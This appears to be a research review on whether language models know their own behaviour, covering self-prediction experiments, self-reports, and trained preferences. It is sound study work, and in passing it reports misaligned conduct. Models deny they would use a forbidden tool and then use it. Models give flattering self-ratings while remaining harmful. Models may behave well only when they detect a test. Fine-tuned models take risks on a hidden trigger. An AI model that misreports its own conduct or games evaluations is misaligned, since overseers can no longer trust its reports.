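*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) compared Qwen3 8B with the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B on much more varied behavior. An AI agent searched models' replies, mostly to real users' prompts, for anything unexpected and then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

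Each predictor saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behavior. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by 15 or less. The experimenters trained both models on 23,944 examples of Qwen's behavior, then repeated the experiment with the same number of examples of Llama's. In both cases, the model predicting the other's behavior matched the model predicting its own. Claude Opus 4.8 did at least about as well as any of the trained models without training on either model's behavior, so a capable model can apparently reach this accuracy from the conversation and edit alone.

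In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. One task was to estimate how likely an edit was to change a model's answer. Qwen3 8B predicted Llama 3.1 8B better than Llama predicted itself. When they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS 20B, however, self-prediction did have an advantage. Zeng and colleagues conclude that general ability matters at least as much as whether a model is predicting itself.

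Qwen's success at predicting Llama doesn't by itself rule out self-knowledge, because a difference in general ability can hide an advantage for self-prediction, as with the two models that Kadavath and colleagues compared on trivia. The useful measure is how much Qwen's lead over Llama shrinks when the target changes from Qwen to Llama.

### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage, although Li and colleagues had found one with nearly the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that predicting varied behavior may require more training data, because both models have to learn the target's general habits before a private signal could help.

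The tasks also differed in how easily a model could simulate its own behavior. With hints, the behavior to predict was a single letter, which a model could plausibly work out internally. In the conversations, it was usually a feature of a long reply, and the correct answer depended on how often that feature appeared across many replies. "Are you sure?" is also harder to simulate than a hint, because the model has to anticipate both its first answer and its reaction to being challenged.

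The outsider also had different information. In the hint task it was given only the question and the hint, while in the conversations it was also given the target's actual reply, which provided much of what the target might have learned by simulating itself. The form of the prediction is a less likely reason. The hint task required the new answer as well as a yes or no, but Qwen also had a large lead on the yes-or-no part, scoring 87.0 to Llama's 70.5 on a measure that weights both outcomes equally.

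None of this explains why Zeng and colleagues' task gave different results for different pairs of models. Qwen may behave less like GPT-OSS than like Llama, which would leave more room for self-prediction to help. Measuring how often each pair's answers change under the same edits would test this. In a November 2026 survey that also considers negative results on sampling temperature, Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favorable conditions, but not universal or reliable.

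### Separating similarity from access

A better comparison would use two near-identical models. An experimenter could fine-tune two copies of a model on different random halves of the same data, so that some of their answers differ. Each copy would then be trained to predict its own answers, using the same number of records. The test would use only new prompts where the two copies' answers differ in the property being predicted.

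Anything the copies share, such as knowledge of the subject or an idea of a typical answer, would lead them to make the same prediction. At most one could then be right, so their average accuracy could not exceed 50%. A clearly higher average would mean that each copy's predictions depend on something particular to that copy. To test whether an outsider could get the same information, the experimenter would also train each copy on the other's records and show it the other's answers to similar prompts.

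Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, come close to this design by comparing a model with its own earlier version. They trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. All the training examples described the model's behavior before this training. A penalty discouraged changes to its ordinary answers, but they still drifted a little.

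Where the old and new behavior differed, the model's explanations matched the new behavior rather than the old 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments of stories from Reddit and 63% for refusals. If the model had been imitating its training examples, its explanations would have fit the old behavior better. Without the penalty, the answers changed more and the explanations did fit the old behavior better.

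When Guo and colleagues changed the model's behavior with separate training alongside the explanation training, the explanations changed to match. This is evidence against the reverse possibility, that learning to give certain explanations changed the model's answers to fit them. In the experiment with hints, they replaced activations at many points in the prompt. Replacements that strongly affected the answer also tended to strongly affect the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The explanation therefore seems to reuse much of the computation that produces the answer, as self-simulation would.

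In the experiments with the more varied conversations, Karvonen and colleagues added a similar penalty when training Qwen3 8B. The penalty kept the model's ordinary behavior almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions about itself, which is what one would expect if those predictions came from reading the conversation.

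## Describing how it would behave

A model may be able to predict one short answer by working it out internally, but it can't do that for a habit that shows up across hundreds of conversations. People still ask chatbots about habits like lying under pressure or giving in to a user who insists the chatbot is wrong. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested whether the replies describe the model that gives them, and concluded that they mostly describe AI assistants in general.

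### Predicting rates instead of answers

Blandfort and Pawar tested twelve model configurations in the summer of 2026. Six were small or mid-sized models. The others were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning. The nine behavioural tests covered, among other things, demographic bias, lying under pressure, rule-breaking by an airline's customer service agent, and blackmail in a fictional company.

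In the sycophancy test, a model answers multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, with 20 questions in each. A simulated user then insists that a different option is correct. The model's rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it then abandons, which might be 10% in algebra and 40% in philosophy. To test self-knowledge, the experimenters describe the situation to the model and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

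The experimenters scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates across subjects. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A model can therefore score well even if its predictions are all too low, as long as they are higher for the subjects where it gives in more often. A model that makes the same prediction for every subject scores 0, as Llama 3.3 70B did by predicting that it would never give in. The experimenters chose their prompts using 34 of the subjects and calculated the final scores on the other 23.

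### How much there is to know

A correlation can be low because the measured rates are noisy. Suppose a model first gets 16 of 20 questions right in each subject and then gives in about a quarter of the time. Chance will typically move its measured rate in a subject by about 11 percentage points. If its true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across subjects, only about 65% of the variation in the measured rates is real. Even a perfect predictor would then reach a correlation of only √0.65, or about 0.81. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this limit, which they call the noise ceiling, for each model on each test and dropped the combinations where it was below 0.71.

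A self-report may also have little to add because all models behave alike. To measure this, the experimenters averaged the rates of the other models and used the average as a prediction, without consulting the model being predicted. If r_pool is the correlation of this average with the model's own rates and c is the noise ceiling, the self-specific share is

1 − (r_pool/c)²

Suppose r_pool is 0.60 in the invented case. The share is then 1 − (0.60/0.81)², so about 45% of the reliable variation between subjects is particular to this model. The other 55% follows a pattern that the models have in common.

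The estimated share was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for rule-breaking by the airline agent. Sycophancy fell in between. We therefore learn very little when a model fails to predict its own exam accuracy better than others do, and more when it fails on the airline test. The share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could contribute, since a model may be unable to report some of what makes it different. It also depends on which other models are in the average, and adding a closely related model would probably lower it.

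### Changing who the question is about

The experimenters varied how much information the predictor received and whom the question was about. The table shows the correlations averaged over all tests and for sycophancy alone. The rows with a past record leave out one of the nine tests.

| Prediction | All tests | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| A model about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.03 |
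| A model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| A model about itself, with its record on other conditions | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| An outside analyst about the model, with the same record | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| A model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| A model about AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact questions, averaged | 0.35 | 0.43 |
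| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 | 0.67 |

When a model sees the exact questions, the correlation between its predictions about itself and its actual behaviour rises from 0.04 to 0.24. But when it sees the same questions and predicts what "capable AI agents in general" would do, those predictions match its own behaviour at least as well. The difference (self minus general) is −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.03.

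The question asked about agents in general, but the description before it still addressed the model as "you", so the model could have imagined itself in the situation and reported the result as typical. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the framing in the third person and repeated the comparison with the six smaller models. With the exact questions, predictions about the model itself reached 0.37 and predictions about a typical assistant 0.38.

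The control with AI agents in general shows that asking about "you" adds nothing, but a model could be drawing on its own tendencies in both versions. When it considers what a typical assistant would do with a particular question, it may work out what it would do itself. In a side experiment, models saw exam questions and predicted how well other models, identified by name, would do on them. The predictions correlated more strongly with the predictor's own results (0.28) than with those of the named model (0.21).

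The experimenters therefore checked whether each model's self-predictions fit its own behaviour better than that of other models. On average, the predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the predictions came only from the model's own tendencies, they would fit other models only to the extent that those models behave the same way. A given model's behaviour correlates at 0.53 with the average of the other models, and would usually correlate less with any single one. The fit to other models should then be at most about 0.27 × 0.53, or 0.14. This calculation is rough because it combines very different tests, but 0.25 is far enough above 0.14 to suggest that most of the predictions' accuracy comes from shared knowledge.

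The advantage was larger while the experimenters were still choosing their prompts. Models then fit their own behaviour better than others' by 0.17 on exam accuracy and 0.21 on the PropensityBench test, where an agent under pressure can use a forbidden tool. On the held-out conditions, these advantages fell to 0.03 and −0.11.

Averaging accounts for much of the 0.35 for other models' answers, which looks like the most damaging result, because it cancels out individual errors. Suppose ten models' predictions each have a correlation of 0.25 with the target's behaviour and 0.45 with one another. Their average will have a correlation of 0.25 × √(10/(1 + 9 × 0.45)), or about 0.35. So the result means that someone can predict a model without using its self-reports, but not that any one of the other models knows the target better than the target knows itself.

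The comparison with an outside analyst tests whether a model can use its own record better than another model can. The analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, read the model's measured rates on some conditions and predicted the rest. It did better than the models themselves, but it may simply be better at reading data. To control for this, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read every model's record, including its own. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

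### Accurate statements from general knowledge

One would expect these results if models rely on a training-data prior about AI assistants. Training text includes research on chatbots, complaints about them and conversations with them. A model can learn from this text that assistants tend to give in when a user pushes back, and do so more on some subjects than others. When asked about its own behaviour, the model can restate this expectation in the first person.

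The statement will often be true, because the model is an AI assistant trained on similar text with similar methods. Similarly, someone who reads that most people underestimate how long a job will take may conclude that they probably will too, and may well be right without having examined how they plan. In the invented sycophancy case, a model with perfect information about the common pattern and none about itself would reach a correlation of 0.60.

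Post-training is a more specific source of such statements. The essay *the void* suggests that the assistant character was filled in partly from what people say about language models. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that a model asked a general question about itself tends to give stock answers, such as that it is helpful and harmless. If a developer trains a model both to be harmless and to call itself harmless, the model's statement may be true by causal bypassing, since the training causes the behaviour and the description separately.

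The prior can't explain accurate predictions of how a model differs from other assistants, so rule-breaking by the airline agent should be the best place to look for self-knowledge. Self-predictions of this rule-breaking reached only 0.11, even when models saw how each task began. But the final scores used only seven tasks, and predicting a long exchange from its opening is difficult even for a model that knows itself.

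### A flattering shift

Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, does change the rates they predict. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models were given the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. In the sycophancy test, models given only a description predicted a rate of giving in that was 8 points below the measured rate for themselves and 5 points above it for AI agents in general.

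The shift went the other way for exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, so "you" doesn't simply make models give lower numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it is more tentative than the main comparisons.

The shift may occur partly because models interpret the two wordings differently. "Would you change your answer?" can be read as a question about policy, and "no" is a reasonable reply even if the model sometimes fails to follow that policy. Asking how many of 100 agents would change their answers calls for an estimate. In the experiments with different wordings, 72% of first-person answers based on a description were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents in general.

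The correlation of 0.04 for direct self-report is also hard to interpret, because a model that flatly denies the behaviour, answering zero every time, hides anything it knows about where it behaves worse. When models only had to choose which of two situations was more likely to bring out the behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.22. So the models probably had some information that they left out of their direct self-reports, though it may have been about assistants in general.

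A technique from surveys on sensitive subjects gave a different result, with an average correlation of 0.00 across four tests. The model gives only the number of listed behaviours it would engage in, and the experimenters compare its totals with and without the behaviour being studied, so the model never has to admit to that behaviour. Reluctance to admit a behaviour therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least if models treat this format as safer than a direct question.

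### Larger models and training on a behavioural record

The experiment did not show that the frontier models described themselves better than the smaller ones. On the four tests suitable for this comparison, the correlation for the frontier models' direct self-reports was only 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a real improvement is still possible. Written reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict their own behaviour from the exact questions, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general.

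Training a model on its own record has a different problem. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on examples that showed several questions of one kind and asked how many of 100 similar questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct response was the model's own measured rate. After training, all four models were better at predicting, on new kinds of questions, how much more often they endorsed a behaviour when doing so meant saying "yes" rather than "no".

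But the training also changed the gap itself, by an average of 5 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B and 27 for Llama 3.3 70B. A model can therefore learn to describe accurately how it behaved before the training, but no longer behave that way. The penalty that Guo and colleagues used to keep ordinary answers stable is one way to reduce this problem.

Fine-tuning can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. The correlation between Llama's predictions of its own demographic bias and its actual bias rose by 0.22, but the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's bias also rose, by 0.13. The remaining 0.09 might be new self-knowledge. This difference was positive for all four models and reached 0.29 for Gemma, so the training may have taught them something about themselves. The training did not consistently improve results on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

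Training Llama on properties of single answers, the method Binder and colleagues used, didn't help with habits either. It raised the model's accuracy on single answers from 46% to 74%, but its self-reports about habits went only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a forthcoming answer is present in the activations, where training can connect it to a report. How often a model gives in across many situations depends on its weights, and no single set of activations need contain that rate. Probing the activations for such rates would test this hypothesis directly.

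### Signs of something model-specific

Some results leave room for self-knowledge. After the experimenters removed what the average behaviour of other models could predict, self-predictions made with the exact questions still correlated at 0.12 with the measured rates. Most of this came from demographic bias (0.15) and sycophancy (0.21). The remaining correlation for direct self-reports was only 0.04, which is compatible with zero.

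A model could also produce this remainder by reading the questions carefully. The average of eleven models imperfectly measures how persuasive a user's pushback is, so a model that judges persuasiveness well can improve on the average without knowing anything about itself. To test this, the experimenters subtracted each model's prediction for AI agents in general from its prediction for itself. If the difference contained self-knowledge, it should correlate with how the model's behaviour differs from the average. With the exact questions, the correlation was −0.03 in the original wording and 0.05 in the third-person wording. The correlation for sycophancy was 0.22 in the third-person wording, which makes it the best candidate for a small amount of self-knowledge, but the negative correlation for exam accuracy (−0.14) suggests that both could be noise.

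The scoring also gives no credit for some true statements. On PropensityBench, every configuration said, based on the description, that it would never use the forbidden tool. This was true in all ten held-out scenarios for GPT-5.5 in both settings and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. The analysis left them out because a rate that is always zero can't correlate with anything. Including them wouldn't make the denials much more informative, though, because the other nine configurations also said they would never use the tool, and then used it.

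A rate of zero may also mean that the model detected the test, since a forbidden tool within easy reach is an obvious clue. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of an evaluation, its measured rates don't show how it acts in ordinary use, and its self-report could be right about its behavior in one setting and wrong about the other. Blandfort and Pawar did not control for this.

### When stated preferences match conduct

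Other researchers have found much closer agreement between what models say and what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models compare 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won the lottery asked which of two recipients to give the money to. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

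The two tasks were almost the same question, however. In the first, the model had to pick the recipient with the most positive impact on the world, and in the second, the one the user should support. A model that applies the same opinion of a charity both times will be consistent without having to describe itself, just as it will be if it twice names Canberra as Australia's capital.

Refusals are more interesting because they are a different kind of behaviour. All five models more often refused to give advice about recipients they had ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. But a controversial recipient might get both a low ranking and more refusals from any AI assistant. Blandfort and Pawar point out that studies like this one lack a baseline that predicts behaviour without consulting the model. Such a baseline could matter a great deal here because *Do LLMs Have Desires?* found that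 stated preferences were broadly similar across models. If one model's ranking predicted another's refusals equally well, the correlation would show only that the models share opinions.

The link to actual performance was much weaker. Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they favored the recipient, but by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. Slama and colleagues also found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they had too few trials to detect a small one. A later paper, *Value Leakage* (2026), reports that models' persistence in such a task did depend on who would receive the donation.

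Consistent preferences also don't guarantee matching behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking for each of seven models predicted 94% of its other stated choices, yet the paper reports a gap between these preferences and what the models did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in standard preference tests, models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than they did in strategic games.

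How closely a model's statements match its choices depends partly on which answers it is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared 24 models' rankings of 16 values with their choices in moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" while ranking the values, because the experimenters then counted only its firm preferences. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many of their correlations fell to around zero or below. A single high or low correlation is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge unless the result holds with other answer formats.

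A self-report can also influence the behaviour it is meant to predict. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviours while varying the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and other settings. The correlation between the models' stated intentions and their behaviour on a sycophancy test was 0.47 when the test followed in the same conversation, and −0.07 when it was in a new one. The self-reports were fairly similar in both cases but the behaviour changed, which suggests that having the questionnaire in the same conversation shaped it.

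For honesty, which the experimenters measured by how models expressed and revised their confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Kocielnik and colleagues think a stable state of the model may influence both the self-report and the behaviour. But the two conversations also shared a system prompt, and an instruction in it could affect both. Having another model read the same system prompt and predict the behaviour would show how much of the 0.53 correlation an outsider could match.

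## Reporting preferences acquired in training

When a model describes its habits, it may only be repeating what people say about AI assistants in general. One way to rule this out is to give a model a tendency that assistants don't usually have and then ask about it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a tendency, such as taking risks, without naming it, and the models could then describe it.

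### Learning to take risks

The simplest of these experiments, which *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* describes and repeats, used 288 questions, each with a safe option and a risky one. In one question, meme A is certain to get 100 likes, while meme B gets either 1,000 or none. The model had to answer with a single letter, and the risky option was sometimes A and sometimes B, so the model could not succeed by learning to prefer one letter. Lindsey recounts that a model trained this way described its attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking".

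In the repetition, the researchers trained two copies of Gemma 3 12B on the same questions, one with the risky answers and one with the safe answers. The copies reached about 97% accuracy on questions they had not seen. On ten further questions about attitudes to risk, each copy leaned toward the answer that fit its training. Both copies had read the same questions, so reading about gambles can't by itself explain the difference. *Behavioral Self-Awareness and Induced Persona Shifts in Fine-Tuned GPT Models* (Cocola, 2025) trained GPT-4o on the same kind of choices and asked it 100 times to name its attitude in one word. The most common answer from the version trained on risky choices was "bold".

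Reporting a hidden condition on its own behavior is a harder test for a model. Betley and colleagues trained some models to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, and these models could report to some extent that they had a trigger. Gemma could not do this. In one attempt, the untrained Gemma and a control model whose choices were unrelated to the trigger claimed to have one more often than the models that did. The researchers suspect that either Gemma is too small or the original result was partly luck. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) also calls this kind of self-awareness unreliable in models that haven't been trained in it. The failure matters because a general lean toward risk could lead a model to call itself bold, but could hardly enable it to report a trigger.

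### One added vector

The simplest rival explanation is that the training makes risk-related words and options more likely in everything the model writes. A model asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" would then say "risk" for the same reason that it picks meme B. This resembles the earlier example of the model pushed toward the word "love".

The Gemma experiment supports this explanation. The researchers ran a passage about poetry through the safe copy and found that, at one layer, the training had added almost the same vector at every token but the first. The vector pointed toward words such as "cautious" and "reduction" and away from "thrilling". They also produced the choices by training a single vector instead of using the usual fine-tuning. Using the same model, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that a vector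 trained this way also produces the self-reports. Rewording the questions about risk to remove "you" changed the answers little. Pushing the activations along the vector affected choices and self-reports at roughly the same layers.

Lindsey takes the same result as a sign of an introspective mechanism, since the vector is inside the model and the report depends on it. Both sides agree that changing the vector changes the report, but they disagree about whether any part of the model uses the vector as information about the model. An experimenter could test this by asking the risky copy how much risk a stranger would accept. If the vector only adds a theme, the estimate for the stranger should rise about as much as the model's estimate for itself. The result with "you" removed suggests that the vector only adds a theme, but it comes from ten questions put to one model.

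Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the vector experiments to two other tendencies that Betley and colleagues had studied: writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model tries to get a user to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first. The table gives the percentage of answers that the experimenters classified as self-aware.

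| What they added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Minimal fine-tuning of one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| A vector extracted from that fine-tuning | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| A vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly unrelated. When the experimenters used one in place of the other, only 10 to 22% of answers counted as self-aware. So no single vector makes a model self-aware in general. Each seems to represent one tendency, as the theme explanation predicts. But the model might also have had a general ability to report its tendencies before the fine-tuning, with each vector only adding a new tendency to report.

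### A familiar character

Another competing explanation is that training shifts the model toward a kind of character it has already learned from text. Bold people in books and forums take risks and call themselves bold. A model that has learned to write like them will do both, so its self-description will be accurate even if it never examines its choices.

Cocola tested this by asking about things unrelated to gambling. The risky GPT-4o also became more likely to prefer a fast-paced, high-risk career, conspiracy media and a bustling festival. When Cocola trained a model toward risk and then toward safety, these preferences rose and fell with its choices. Another version, trained on abstract lotteries with random odds and payoffs, also learned to choose riskily, but its change in character and its self-descriptions were weaker. The experiment is small and self-published, with only three questions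 about character, but the lotteries are a useful comparison because the model acquired the behavior from them without a clear description of it.

More evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found internal features that represent misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" that strongly controls the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a common interpretation of this finding, which is that insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than it fits a competent assistant, so training on it moves the model toward that character.

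*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-generated questions and answers based on the same material did. The theme alone therefore seems not to be enough. The answers may matter because they show the model how to behave when someone addresses it, although their machine-written style could also be responsible.

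Models' descriptions of their own character change with this kind of training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models were and asked the models to rate themselves. Across 15 models, the correlation between measured harmfulness and self-ratings was 0.79.

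After the retraining on trivia, self-rated harm fell more than measured harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, self-rated harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while measured harm fell from 0.71 to 0.43. The smaller models in particular remained harmful while describing themselves as mostly harmless. If the self-ratings came from the models' actual tendencies, they would probably have stayed higher. But the harm score counted only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, so a model could get a high score even if most of its replies were harmless.

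### Preferences nobody would guess

The character explanation works only if the tendency belongs to a recognizable type. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) therefore trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on randomly generated preferences. They invented 100 buyers, each shopping for one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, wanted a condo. Each pair of options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The training data included 50 choices by each buyer but not the weights.

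Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau later used the same design with Gregor Samsa choosing washing machines. To score a machine, rescale each attribute so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1, multiply by the weight and add up the results:

score = Σ weight × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose prices run from $400 to $1,200, noise runs from 40 to 80 decibels, and Samsa's weights are −40 for price and +100 for noise. Samsa then dislikes high prices and likes loud machines.

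| Machine | Price | Noise | Rescaled price and noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600 | 50 dB | 0.25, 0.25 | −10 + 25 = 15 |
| B | $1,000 | 70 dB | 0.75, 0.75 | −30 + 75 = 45 |

In the training example, Samsa chooses B, which is both more expensive and louder, although anyone relying on common sense would have picked A. This choice shows only that the two weights add up to more than zero. Suppose Samsa also prefers a $400 machine at 60 decibels, which scores 50, to a $1,200 machine at 70 decibels, which scores 35. Together, the two choices imply that the noise weight is positive and that the price weight is negative and between a quarter and all of the noise weight's size. More choices would narrow this range. When asked, a model that reports its preferences accurately should give weights close to −40 for price and +100 for noise, even though every example it saw contained only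 a choice.

Plunkett and colleagues used new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also asked the models how heavily each attribute counted, in separate conversations where the models could not see their earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

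The preference training might have left some of a model's common-sense preferences in place, and the model could then have guessed those. To check, the experimenters asked the models the same questions before that training. Those answers correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini, which rules out common sense as an explanation for nearly all of the result. The models are also unlikely to be describing a familiar character, because few fictional characters have randomly chosen preferences, such as wanting a noisy washing machine.

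The models might still have learned about Macbeth rather than about themselves. Someone who reads 50 of Macbeth's choices can learn what he likes in a condo and report it without introspecting. In their summary of the work, Plunkett and colleagues say they later got similar results without the characters, by having the models make their own choices.

The experimenters also trained the models on examples of correct reports for 50 of the buyers and tested them on the other 50. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences that the experimenters had never instilled, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This generalization is impressive, but these preferences were not set by random weights, so another model that knows what people usually want in a cereal might predict them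 equally well.

### Accurate reports that arrive late

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models so that they could look inside them. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters by adding an adapter, a small set of new parameters, and leaving the original parameters unchanged. They measured agreement as the correlation between the weights a model reported and the weights its choices implied.

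Before any preference training, every model larger than 0.6B already had agreement above chance, and larger models had more. This is probably because a model uses common sense both to choose a washing machine and to say what matters in one. Common sense can therefore produce an accurate self-report without the model knowing anything about itself, which is why the random weights are needed.

Models of all sizes learned to make the right choices, but in this first comparison only the 32B model began to regain its initial agreement between reports and choices. The 4B and 8B models ended with negative agreement, so their reports tended to be the opposite of what they did. This can't be explained by the models falling back on common sense, which is unrelated to random weights on average and should therefore produce agreement of about zero. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation.

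With better training settings, the 32B model did learn to report accurately, long after it had learned to choose.

| Point in training | Correlation of choices with intended weights | Agreement of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

No training example asked for a report, so the preferences themselves must have changed in some way that made them reportable. The experimenters picked these settings from 15 random combinations partly because the settings led to accurate reports, so the result shows that such reports can emerge, not that they usually do. Gemma 4 31B also learned to report accurately in some runs, but without the delay.

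Atkinson and colleagues suspected that the model stores the preferences in a different place as training continues. They removed the adapter's layers one after another and found that the later version depended on layers about five or six earlier than the first version did. They then trained a 14B model, which has 40 layers, on only its first 10, 15 or 20. Its reports were much more accurate than when they trained every layer. Training only later layers gave agreement near or below zero. They think the model's existing machinery for describing things can use the preferences only if they are available early enough.

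### Comparing choice and report

If a report is grounded in the process behind a choice, the same parts of the model should matter for both. One way to find out which parts matter is activation patching, the method behind the haggis experiment, in which researchers copy an internal value from one run into another and see how much the answer changes. This takes a new run for every value. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a much faster approximation:

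estimated effect = change in the value × slope

The slope is how much an answer's score changes for each unit change in a value. If copying would raise the value by 2 and the slope is 0.1, the estimated effect on the score is 0.2. A computer can calculate the slopes for all the values together. Atkinson and colleagues applied this to an adapter by turning it up from off to fully on, averaging the slope over seven steps because it changes along the way.

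This gives one list of scores for choosing and another for reporting. The similarity of the two lists is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions and 0 if the lists are unrelated. For each of 32 new buyers, the experimenters used a second, smaller adapter to teach the buyer's preferences to each of the early and late versions of the 32B model. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models built on the late version, which reported accurately, and 0.08 for those built on the early version, which did not. The difference of 0.26 has a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.36.

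The scores are only estimates, so they also tested the components directly. They switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task came back. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of that effect.

This is the best evidence so far that accurate reports use some of the same machinery as choices. But all 32 accurate models share one starting point and all 32 inaccurate ones share another, so anything else that changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000 could explain the difference. The early version reported some buyers' preferences better than others, so a comparison within that version avoids this problem. In that comparison, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38.

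The groups also overlap, so the similarity can't reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", meaning that its reports are true but come from a process unconnected with its choices.

### Causal bypassing

In causal bypassing, a report is accurate but doesn't depend on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025) argue in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* that this threatens any experiment that changes a model and then checks whether its reports change too. To rule out bypassing, an experimenter needs an intervention that changes the state but has no other plausible way of making the report accurate.

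Fine-tuning is a poor intervention by this standard, because the same examples can change both what a model does and what it says about itself. Morris and Plunkett quote Betley and colleagues as acknowledging that their results could be two separate effects of the same training data. The vector experiments change the model much less, but the vector still affects both the model's choice and the words of its report. Nobody has shown that the vector makes the model more likely to say "bold" by making it more likely to choose meme B. The results of Vaugrante and colleagues are open to the same objection. The self-ratings fell faster than the measured harm, as might happen if retraining affected the two separately.

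Random weights make the right answer hard to guess, but training on 50 of Samsa's choices could still teach a model to prefer loud machines and, separately, to state that preference. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this and take no position on whether their models introspect.

Atkinson and colleagues come closest to passing the test, because they intervened on the components themselves and found that choices and accurate reports share some of them. This makes it less likely that the model has two entirely separate copies of a preference, but it doesn't show what the shared components contain.

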